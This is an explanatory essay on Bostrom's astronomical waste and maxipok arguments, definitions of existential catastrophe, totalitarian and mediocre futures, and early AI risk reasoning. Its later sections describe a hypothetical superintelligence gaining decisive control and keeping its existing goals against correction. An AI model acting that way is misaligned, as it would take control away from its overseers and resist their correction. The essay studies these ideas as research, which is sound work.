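# Maxipok, astronomical waste and the extinction focus of early AI risk work

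## What do astronomical waste and maxipok mean?

Astronomical waste is the value lost when the resources of the universe go unused because intelligent life settles space late or never does. Maxipok is the rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the two terms in papers published in 2002 and 2003. He argued then, and again in 2013, that the future could contain so much value that securing it should come before almost any other altruistic aim. Early writers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) drew on that argument.

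The argument relies on expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives. Someone who goes by expected value alone will prefer it to a project that is certain to save 90.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most, or at least very much, in choosing what to do now. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong version. Thornley's *Summary* of their paper describes it as the view that far-future impact is "the most important feature of our actions today". The reason is mainly that the future could contain far more value than the present. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord compares the value of the whole future with that of the present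 century by multiplying the number of centuries by how many times better the average future century is than this one. He thinks either number could be a billion or more.

An existential catastrophe either brings Earth-originating intelligent life to an early end or permanently destroys most of what that life could have achieved. Human extinction is only one of the four classes of existential catastrophe that Bostrom describes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If our descendants changed themselves so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe. The species could also survive an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans alive much as we conserve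 giant pandas.

An AI system of that sort would be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue goals its makers or users did not intend. "Alignment" refers both to the absence of this problem and to the research that tries to prevent it. Bostrom lists machine intelligence, biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology among the future technologies that seem to carry significant existential risk.

To explain why losing everything is different in kind from losing nearly everything, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher whose work in the 1980s did much to make future people a subject of ethics. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the 1% who survive could rebuild, and the Earth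 will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater. Bostrom extended Parfit's argument beyond Earth and estimated the numbers involved.

### The 2003 calculation

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with stars that are burning now with nobody there to use their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives, so each year without one has an opportunity cost: the good that those resources would have produced. Bostrom wants a lower bound on this loss. Milan Ćirković had estimated it at 10⁴⁶ lives or more per century, based on the rate at which entropy increases, but this assumed that a civilisation could use all the lost entropy, and no known technology comes remotely close to that.

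Bostrom's own estimate needs three inputs. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, has about 10¹³ stars. A computer built around a star with advanced nanotechnology could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating enough of a person's surroundings to make the experience convincing adds little. So the supercluster could run

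10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay costs about 10³⁸ potential lives. A century has some three billion seconds in it, which makes the loss roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second; Bostrom gives it as about 10²⁹.

These are simulated people, and the figure is worthless to anyone who doubts that a computer running the right program would have experiences. For such a reader Bostrom has a second estimate. Let an average star support 10¹⁰ biological humans. The supercluster then holds 10²³ of them, and the loss comes to more than 10¹³ lives per second. That is fifteen orders of magnitude smaller and still more than ten trillion people for every second of delay. He is relaxed about the exact figures, and he has some right to be, since an error of a factor of a million in any one input would leave the total absurdly large. (He stops at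 the supercluster because the larger the region, the likelier it is that some other civilisation will have reached parts of it first.)

### Why speed seems to win, and then loses

Utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. Taken by itself, the calculation seems to oblige them to drop everything else and push for faster technological progress. Someone who advanced technology, or the economic growth behind it, by enough to bring settlement forward one second would add some 10²⁹ lives to the history of the universe, far more than any hospital or famine relief fund could save.

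Bostrom rejects that conclusion because it leaves out the chance that settlement never happens. A delay loses only the value of the years of delay, whereas a catastrophe loses the value of all the years that would have followed. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Suppose the supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives per century for a billion years, a cautious duration because galaxies last for billions. A billion years is 10⁷ centuries, so the whole future would contain 10⁴⁵ lives. Raising the chance of that future by one percentage point adds 10⁴³ lives in expectation, while each century of delay subtracts 10³⁸. The gain therefore equals the loss from a delay of 10⁵ centuries, or 10 million years. If the future lasts five billion years instead, the break-even delay is 50 million years.

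The 10³⁸ cancels out because the break-even delay is the reduction in risk multiplied by the length of the future. The biological figure, or any other, would also give 10 million years. The giant population figures matter for comparing either speed or safety with ordinary charity. The choice between speed and safety depends on how long the future is compared with any delay we could cause, and those delays run to years or decades. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay breaks even if it lowers existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point.

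Later work on cosmology gives an even wider margin. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) asked how quickly the expansion of space carries galaxies out of our reach. The absolute loss is large, about three galaxies a year. But some 20 billion are within reach, and the reachable volume shrinks by only one part in 5 billion annually, so losing 1% of it takes 50 million years. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of reaching the launch date by one part in 5 billion. Very long delays would still matter, since about a fifth of the galaxies would move out of reach in a billion years. All of this assumes that the standard model of an accelerating universe is right.

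According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the wiki of the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's discussion site), a decade of failing to use the universe well might waste a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade wastes a thousandth of it in expectation, a million times as much.

Ord explains more generally why the two sides scale so differently by drawing humanity's history as a curve, with value per year on the vertical axis, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Moving the whole curve a year earlier swaps one year at today's level for one extra year at the final level. That gain may be large if the final level is high, but doubling the length of the future doesn't change it, while it doubles what a catastrophe would destroy. The gain from speed also depends on humanity's end date being fixed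 by something external, such as the stars burning out, as Bostrom's sum in effect supposes. If faster progress brings the end forward too, humanity goes through the same history with a year cut out, and speed is slightly harmful. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* argues that we know very little about which of these cases we are in.

New technologies are the source of most of the risk, but some of them reduce it, so maxipok can favor speeding up some technologies rather than slowing all of them. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) recommends differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and accelerating protective ones. He included superintelligence among the technologies to accelerate, despite its dangers, because he thought we would have to face those dangers at some point anyway and it could help with the other risks.

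The sum has one weakness that has nothing to do with ethics. It assumes we get the whole billion years once we avoid the present danger. If the risk of catastrophe instead stays at 1% per century for ever, the expected length of the future is only 100 centuries, and taking a percentage point off this century's risk is worth about one century of value, where the earlier sum gave 100,000. The philosopher David Thorstad presses this objection in *High Risk, Low Reward*. According to the paper's summary, the enormous values return if we live in a "time of perils", a fairly short stretch of high risk followed by a very long stretch of very low risk, but Thorstad finds the usual arguments for that picture unconvincing. Bostrom argues for it on the grounds that a civilisation spread over many self-sustaining colonies cannot die in a single disaster, will have few dangerous technologies left to discover,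 and will have superintelligent advice. These are decent reasons, but they concern a civilisation nobody has observed, and the figure of 10 million years depends on them.

The phrase "astronomical waste" has also changed meaning as the argument's focus moved from delay to catastrophe. In 2003, Bostrom used it for the loss from delay, which he concluded mattered less than the loss from catastrophe. People now mostly use it for the loss from extinction or failed expansion. The EA Forum gives several examples, including Carl Shulman writing of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and suggests "astronomical stakes" as a clearer term for this second meaning. The looser usage persists, so readers have to check which loss a writer means.

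### What the argument assumes about value

Bostrom addresses his conclusion mainly to utilitarians, but he thinks the loss is also enormous according to many other moral views, provided they share a few features.

One assumption is that the value of lives adds up, so a person's welfare counts just as much however many other happy people exist. Welfare here can include friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, not only pleasure. Some things of value may not add up this way. Even if diversity matters and each extra billion people adds less of it, the conclusion holds as long as some other significant part of what matters keeps growing with the number of people. The assumption excludes views that count only people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom treats those views separately, and speed matters more under them.

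Another is that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Economists usually discount the future, giving a benefit a fixed percentage less weight for each year until it arrives. *the discount rate is not zero*, an essay from the effective altruism community, calculates that at 1% a year, the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now counts for less than a third of that of one person alive today. Ord argues that the good reasons for discounting money do not apply to well-being. A dollar is worth less later because people will be richer and because a dollar in hand can earn interest. People may be impatient about their own treats, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent to when a benefit reaches somebody else. The chance that nobody will be around to benefit should be treated as a probability rather than as a reason to discount well-being.

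Bostrom says his conclusion about the size of the loss would hold under "some degree" of discounting, and he is right. Discounting 10³⁸ lives at 1% a year for a thousand years still leaves about 5 × 10³³. Discounting weakens the preference for safety over speed much more. At 1% a year, an endless steady stream of value is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years of it, so a percentage point of safety justifies about one year of delay instead of 10 million. A person who discounts at that rate could accept all of Bostrom's astronomical inputs and still reasonably prioritize speed.

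The remaining assumption, which Bostrom calls weak, is that the future lives would be worth living. Most people think that present lives are typically worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster would likely be able to give its members at least minimally good conditions. However, those in charge might not use that ability. This possibility matters little to the 2003 calculation, which requires only that lives be good on the whole, but it matters much more when deciding which future to aim for.

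### The rule and the slogan

Maxipok predates the 2003 calculation. It appears in *Existential Risks* (2002), with the same qualifications that Bostrom attached to it in 2013. In the 2013 version, he tells altruists to "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", and he counts as OK "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". The name is short for **maxi**mise the **p**robability of an **OK** outcome.

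Bostrom's 2013 argument for maxipok works even if humanity never leaves Earth. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, with lives of about a century, there are 10¹⁶ lives to come. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Including people on other planets or simulated minds makes the number far larger. Bostrom concedes in a note that there are unresolved problems about how to reason with extremely small chances of extremely large gains, but he did not think the probabilities in question were tiny. In 2002 he considered it misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25%. In 2013 he reported that people who had studied the matter typically gave 10–20% for the century, though he admitted that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgment.

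Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the principle that one should choose the action with the best worst-case outcome, but the two have very different implications. No action can reduce existential risk to zero. In Bostrom's example, a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might reach us at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst case for every action, so under maximin we should all do whatever would be most enjoyable if the end were near, such as partying. Maxipok takes the probability of disaster into account, so under it even a dull programme that cuts the risk from 10% to 5% is better than any party. In welfare economics, following John Rawls, "maximin" can also mean a concern for the worst-off classes in society, and this objection does not necessarily apply to that principle.

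Bostrom says in both the 2002 and 2013 papers that maxipok is at best a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle, since there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. It is useful for setting priorities because altruism is scarce and people tend to direct it to projects that feel good. He is much blunter in the 2003 paper, where he writes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, and that their whole imperative to maximise expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

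As instructions, the slogan and the rule are equivalent, because minimising the probability of existential catastrophe is the same as maximising the probability of avoiding it. They differ in strength and audience. Under the slogan, one kind of utilitarian need consider nothing else when making a decision. The rule of thumb is for anyone acting from impersonal concern for humankind, and it allows exceptions. The mild version came first, so the later paper should not be read as a retreat. Many readers today still take maxipok in the strong sense. *Beyond Existential Risk*, for example, quotes the "rule of thumb" wording but sets out to refute the claim that existential risk reduction should be the sole priority of altruists who care equally about all times.

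The difference has practical consequences. If an existential catastrophe leaves almost nothing of value, the expected value of the future is roughly the probability of avoiding one multiplied by how good the future is if we do, but following maxipok means maximizing only the probability. Suppose one plan gives a 90% chance of an OK future worth 100 units, and another gives an 89% chance of an OK future worth 110. Someone following maxipok would choose the first. The expected values are 90 and 97.9, so a utilitarian should choose the second, and someone who holds maxipok as a rule of thumb can treat this case as an exception.

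## Where did early lists of existential risk put tyranny and mediocre futures?

Maxipok's recommendations depend on which outcomes count as existential catastrophes, and Bostrom's lists always included some in which people survive. In *Existential Risks*, he sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He calls a risk "terminal" if it either kills its victims or cripples their prospects for good. Terminal risks to one person can include a life sentence as well as a fatal car crash, and those to a whole people include permanent enslavement as well as genocide. An existential risk is a terminal risk to humankind as a whole. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom excludes it because humanity could eventually recover. He includes a permanent, repressive world government.

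*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, complains that this sets the bar far too high, because global disasters that cause mass suffering without extinction don't qualify. That is true of disasters from which humanity recovers, but permanent ones can qualify even if nobody dies.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The 2002 paper lists four classes of existential risk. In a bang, a fairly sudden disaster wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", a stage at which people or their successors have capacities far beyond ours. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but amounts to "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

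Tyranny appears in two of these classes. The crunch version is a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world, makes revolt impossible through surveillance or mind control, and stops technological progress. Bostrom cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The shriek version is an intolerant world government that achieves only a small part of the good its posthuman technology makes possible. Bostrom thought a small group might create such a regime if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. The AI would then do what its owners wanted, so misalignment would not be the cause of the disaster.

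Badly programmed superintelligence also appears twice. Bostrom ranks it fourth of eleven bangs, which he lists in rough order of probability. His example is a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. A one-sentence entry among the shrieks describes a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals.

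In 2002, Bostrom gave no separate probabilities for the classes, but he did compare them. He wrote that crunches seemed much less likely than bangs and advised against letting them dominate our thinking. He also wrote that shrieks, which included high-technology tyranny, appeared to have "substantial probability" and deserved a serious place in strategic planning.

The whimper that worried Bostrom most comes from competition. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and those that spent resources on play, art or other unproductive activities would lose ground to those that spent everything on growth. The winners might not even be conscious. He suggests changing the incentives, for example by taxing minds that have no hobbies, but this fails if some societies refuse to join in and outcompete the rest. The only solution may therefore be a singleton, a single decision-making power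 at the highest level with no effective rival in the world. Bostrom stresses that a singleton could be a democratic world government with a great variety of people and groups inside it. But it could also be the repressive regime from his list of shrieks, so the concentration of power that may be needed to protect against one class of existential risk makes another possible.

### The four classes of 2013

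By 2013 Bostrom had reorganised the list around technological maturity, meaning capabilities that give close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. In this scheme, "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, including machines.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Examples | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity ends before technological maturity | A disaster that kills everyone | Bang |
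| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Collapse without recovery; a stable regime that blocks new technology | Crunch |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" | Unconscious machines; wasteful competition between factions | Shriek, or the whimper of competition |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Conquest by hostile aliens | Whimper |

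Flawed realization is the class most relevant to tyranny and mediocrity. In its definition, "irremediably" means nobody can feasibly fix the flaw afterwards, and "dismally" means the outcome allows only a small part of the value that was otherwise possible. Bostrom's example is a future in which machines without conscious experience replace biological intelligence. The machines might run an immensely rich and capable civilisation, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

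His milder examples, which are less often remembered, include a future with some consciousness but much less than a better use of resources would have produced. Others are a future with vast numbers of minds far less happy than they could have been, and one with very happy minds in a world that lacks some other crucial ingredient of a good future. None of these cases requires a tyrant or even any suffering. On this definition, a galaxy of mildly contented people could be an existential catastrophe if it permanently displaced something many times better.

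Bostrom thought the other three classes were of "comparable seriousness" to extinction. But he set subsequent ruination aside for practical purposes, because he thought all we can do about events after technological maturity is to get there in good condition.

### Caplan on world totalitarianism

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave tyranny its fullest early treatment in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Ćirković edited. Totalitarian governments try to remake human behaviour by force. The main ones of the twentieth century together killed over 100 million civilians but did not last very long, and Caplan asks whether their short duration was inherent in the system or an accident.

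He thinks the decline of totalitarianism was mostly an accident. The Nazis fell only because they lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes softened because their successors were less committed. Economic failure doesn't explain the change, since communist rule was very secure while millions starved, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. Later leaders lost their resolve because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by isolating itself, but then it stops learning from abroad, falls behind, and may eventually become easy to conquer.

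A totalitarian world state would escape this trap. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind any rivals. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable. Caplan therefore fears technologies that solve the problem of succession: brain scans that expose secret doubters in the party, genetic screening or engineering for docility, and drugs or treatments that keep the dictator alive. He thinks better surveillance of ordinary citizens would add little, because past regimes kept order well enough without it. Bostrom had put surveillance first among the things that could make a world regime permanent.

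Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease over that period, and rises to 25% if it drops to one. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would change his estimate much less, to 3% if parents remain free to use it as they like and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

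These numbers do not fit well with the rest of the chapter. Caplan writes that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". If "likely" means more than an even chance, and world government means one country, then the 25% figure alone implies a risk above 12.5%. For the total to stay at 5%, the chance of ending up with one country must be at most 20%. Caplan admits to a good deal of guesswork, and his estimates are more useful for showing that he thinks political centralisation drives the risk than for measuring its size.

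Caplan's 5% is also not an estimate of existential catastrophe, because a tyranny could last 1,000 years and then give way to a full recovery, having taken up only a millionth of a billion-year future. Only regimes that never end, or that ruin what follows them, belong on Bostrom's list, and Caplan does not estimate how many would. He suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Bostrom's 2013 paper mentions fates worse than death in a note but does not explore them. Later writers call risks of vast suffering s-risks.

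In the most detailed early study of permanent tyranny, Caplan also largely dismissed the idea that AI could lead to it. Bostrom had suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the others. Caplan found this highly implausible because modern communications would stop the leader from keeping its monopoly for long enough. He expected any world government to begin democratically, but feared what it might turn into.

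### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, which he describes as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". The EA Forum's wiki explains that he then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Some want an enforced dystopia, nobody wants an undesired one, and most or all want a desired one.

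Caplan's regime is an enforced dystopia, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. In an undesired dystopia, everyone might prefer a different world but be unable to reach it. Shortform, which publishes book summaries, gives the example of competition for low costs and high incomes that leaves most people in bleak conditions on very low wages.

A desired dystopia is harder for the people living in it to recognise. Bostrom describes a case that fits, though he doesn't use the term. A perfectly reliable genie offers humanity any future it wishes for, and everyone agrees on the one that looks best, but it turns out to be dismally flawed. A civilisation could go wrong in this way without an oppressor or a dissatisfied population.

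According to *Book Reviews* (2025), Ord put the probability of existential catastrophe this century at roughly one in six. This 2020 estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe, so it doesn't show how worried he was about dystopia in particular.

### Listed but little studied

Early writers did much less work on these outcomes than their prominence in the lists would suggest. Bostrom remarked in 2013 that most discussion of existential risk had dealt with extinction alone. His own policy advice of 2002 had the same imbalance. He recommended more money for tracking asteroids, a watchdog for dangerous physics experiments, and better epidemic monitoring and stockpiles of antidotes. He noted that nuclear war already had a vast literature. He proposed no programme to prevent a repressive world regime, and the closest he came was a remark in favour of traditions that help democracies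 prosper.

Some of his advice might even make such a regime more likely. He recommends vigorously pursuing surveillance technology because it makes regulations easier to enforce, and he wants powerful states to be ready to use force against countries that develop dangerous nanotechnology without adequate controls. He is more cautious in the 2013 paper, where he concedes in a note that continual monitoring of the whole world population would, without good safeguards, create "very significant existential risks" of its own, including repressive totalitarianism.

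Caplan applied this point to the whole field. Totalitarian movements grow when many people believe that a grave danger demands great sacrifices, and he feared that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the justification for a world government. He accepted that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action, but he thought history showed that people underrate moderation and inaction. His warning applies with some force to anyone who accepts the astronomical numbers, since stakes that large can seem to justify almost any sacrifice.

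In 2013, Bostrom named totalitarianism, along with machine superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology, among the important subjects that new research money might bypass in favour of smaller risks that established disciplines find easier to study. Superintelligence now has its own research field. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, identifies nobody whose work focuses entirely on its subject, and very roughly estimates spending on somewhat related problems, such as human rights and democratic backsliding, at $10 million to $100 million. It also gives a reasonable explanation for the neglect, which is that most totalitarian states have ended through war, resistance or failed successions, and an individual researcher or donor can do little about any of these.

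### How much must be lost?

Bostrom's definitions may also leave out smaller permanent losses, because they require the loss of potential to be "drastic" or the flaw to be "dismal". If civilisation settled permanently into institutions that delivered 70% or 95% of the value it could have had, neither loss would obviously be drastic. Both futures would then be OK outcomes under maxipok, ranked no lower than the best possible future.

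Yet the losses are enormous by the standards that made extinction seem so important. If the future would otherwise certainly go as well as possible, permanently losing 5% of its value is as bad in expectation as a five-percentage-point risk of extinction, and losing 30% is six times as bad. Bostrom argued in 2013 that flawed realizations count as existential catastrophes because persistent inefficiencies add up to a very large loss over a very long future. He wrote that a temporary dip in welfare might be worth accepting for "a slightly more efficient long-term realization" of our potential. His reasoning also applies to inefficiencies that aren't drastic. The gap matters in practice only if middling futures are likely and can last, and both claims are disputed.

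Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, raise a different problem with the definition. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. People who worry about existential risk want to prevent just this sort of event. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, so it seems odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

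Suppose the future was worth 100 units in expectation before the takeover, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of a full escape is 1%. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1, which makes it an existential catastrophe whatever happens later. If the hope of escape is then lost, most of the remaining expected value is lost too, which is another existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a successful escape an "existential eucatastrophe", a large gain in expected value.

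Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes this kind of definition more exact. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E_C[V] > α × (E[V] − E_X[V]).

Here E[V] is the expected value of the world as things stand, E_C[V] is what it would be if C happened, and E_X[V] is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The difference in brackets is the value that depends on humanity's survival, and α is the fraction of it that has to be lost. Greaves prefers to count in E_C[V] only what C would cause, not what it would reveal. She imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. When they discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, but the discovery has not made the future any worse.

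Greaves says that setting α at 90% would do and that 50% would also be reasonable, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague and its definition should be too. At either level, losses of 30% and 5% don't qualify. Lowering α to 25% would include the 30% loss and still exclude the 5% loss, but it is hard to see why 25% would be the right threshold. Whether a loss qualifies also depends on how we divide history into events. Two successive losses of 30% leave 49% of the original value. If α is 50%, neither loss is an existential catastrophe, but the two counted as a single event would be. The same is true of fourteen successive losses of 5%.

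The definitions also measure the loss from different starting points, and for mediocre futures this may matter more than the choice of α. Suppose the best attainable future is worth 100, but most of the likely ones are poor, so the expected value is only 20. The world then settles permanently into a future worth 15. It has lost a quarter of its expected value, which is not a catastrophe on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition even with α at 50%. Yet it will realise only 15% of what was attainable, and Bostrom could well call that dismal. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe under his definition. They find it more natural to reserve the word for events that make our prospects worse. On their usage, a civilisation that was always heading for mediocrity can arrive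 there without an existential catastrophe.

The vague threshold for "existential catastrophe" does harm mainly because maxipok uses the term to set a goal, not just to label very bad events. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a forum post, argues that terms of this kind have entrenched old heuristics and drawn people away from comparing expected values. For example, someone who asks only whether a permanent loss of 30% is existential will probably answer no and move on, although on the assumptions above that loss would be worse in expectation than a 20% risk of extinction.

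## Why did early AI risk writers see alignment as pass or fail?

Early AI risk writers hardly discussed permanent losses of 5% or 30% of the future's value. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was their main theorist. He expected the first machine much smarter than humans to end up controlling everything. He thought the future would go extremely well if the machine's goals were right, and would be close to worthless if they left out something important. Someone who expects only those two results has little reason to plan for mediocre futures and a strong reason to work on the technical problem of giving a machine the right goals.

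Early AI risk writers thought that people would probably build a superintelligence at some point, and that the first one might gain decisive control of the world. Its goals would then determine what happened to all the resources that civilisation ever reached. If those goals missed part of human value, they would produce almost nothing of worth. If the goals were right, the superintelligence could also deal with the other existential risks.

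### How one machine could gain control

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The claim that one will eventually exist is the least demanding of the five claims. Yudkowsky (2008) found it implausible that our species could continue indefinitely without any mind ever exceeding the present upper limit on intelligence. That argument doesn't depend on when this happens, and Bostrom's book doesn't assume that a breakthrough is near either.

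Control depends much more on speed. An AI that can rewrite its own code can improve the part of itself that makes improvements. Yudkowsky compares this with the first nuclear reactor to show how steady work could lead to a sudden leap. Physicists built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite, and the reaction kept dying away until each fission caused, on average, at least one more. If each self-improvement by an AI leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement produces an expected total of about 1,700 before the process stops. At 1.0006, which is about a tenth of one per cent higher, the expected total has no limit.

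The comparison shows that a leap is possible, but not that one is likely. A self-improving AI may find the easy improvements first. Each one would then lead to fewer further improvements than the last, and the process would slow down. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not calculate this precisely, but he considered sharp jumps in intelligence the most likely case.

He also thought it physically possible for a machine to compute a million times as fast as a brain, so that it could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He imagined such a mind going from solving protein folding to working nanotechnology in about a week, though he stressed that this was only his guess. Human institutions could do very little in a week. He therefore expected a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. He cited humans as a precedent,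 since they got slightly ahead of the chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology.

Bostrom calls a lead of this kind a decisive strategic advantage. A superintelligence with this advantage could form a singleton, the single top-level decision-maker he had discussed since 2002. He says only that the first superintelligence might obtain such an advantage.

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one of Bostrom's chapters, explains his "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", the level of capability at which a singleton could take over much of the accessible universe if it was patient and careful about existential risks. The threshold appears to be low, and human intelligence is already sufficient to meet it. On this account, danger and disunity are bigger obstacles to settling the galaxies than lack of intelligence, and a machine with no rivals would not face the obstacle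 of disunity.

Bostrom estimates that the resources at stake, which he calls the cosmic endowment, could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, or the equivalent of 10⁵⁸ human lives. His 2003 assumptions implied that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10⁴⁵ lives over a billion years, which is ten trillion times fewer. If one machine's goals determine how all of these resources are used, choosing those goals matters more than almost anything else people do this century.

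### Why nearly right goals might be worth nothing

These arguments are alarming only if very intelligent machines can't be relied on to have good goals. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky mocks the assumption that they can as the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", the inference that because a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. The inference leaves out whether making cheesecake would be one of the machine's goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalizes this point by holding that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so we can't infer a superintelligence's aims from its abilities.

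*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's outline of the book, combines this thesis with the claim that a superintelligence could bring all resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. The outline describes existential catastrophe as the extinction of human civilisation, which is narrower than Bostrom's own definition. The mistake is easy to make when the example is a machine that takes people apart for raw materials.

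A machine with bad goals would also have no motive to correct them. Yudkowsky says he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. An AI that can rewrite its goals will likewise judge any proposed change by the goals it already has, so it will probably keep whatever goals it has when it gains control.

How much would a small mistake in those goals cost? Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, answers that it could cost everything. Unless the future is the work of minds that reliably inherit human morals in detail, he writes, it will "contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines three minds that have nearly all of our values and lack one:

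- A mind without boredom replays a single, highly optimised experience until the end of time.
- A mind that values good feelings, but not the things the feelings are about, goes through the joy of discovery and love without discovering anything or loving anyone.
- A mind that doesn't value subjective experience makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this is possible.)

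Yudkowsky argues that most possible minds wouldn't get bored as humans do, even though boredom is useful. He accepts that a mind needs to explore to find good options, but he thinks most would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. In his view, wanting novelty for its own sake is a particular product of human evolution. He also denies that he is being parochial. He expects a good future to be full of beings whose lives we couldn't understand, but he thinks such a future will come about only if something that values it acts to create it.

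The essay gives the conclusion of an argument that Yudkowsky says takes up about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts. The three minds are illustrations that depend on two assumptions he doesn't separate. One is about how values combine. Suppose a good life has a hundred ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1. A missing ingredient lowers the life's value by 1% if that value is the average of the scores, but reduces it to zero if it is their product. Yudkowsky claims only that more than one ingredient would reduce the value to zero if it were missing. That is very plausible for conscious experience, but less plausible for novelty, because a single wonderful experience repeated forever might still be worth something.

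The other assumption is that a machine will produce none of what it doesn't value. A commenter on the forum post *On the fragility of values* objects that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without anyone trying to maximise it. Some human goods might also be by-products. This is unlikely, however, for anything that needs resources a powerful machine could use for something else.

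The post itself argues that values are fairly robust once somebody has spelled them out completely, and that the fragility lies in the initial definition. A short proof shows why. Let U be the true value of an outcome, and suppose the machine maximises U + W, where W is an error that always lies between 0 and 1. Call the outcome it chooses x and the truly best outcome y. Since the machine prefers x,

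U(x) + W(x) ≥ U(y) + W(y), and therefore U(x) ≥ U(y) − 1.

An error that stays small in every possible outcome is harmless, even under extreme optimisation. If the best future is worth a million units and the most we can lose is one, the loss is negligible.

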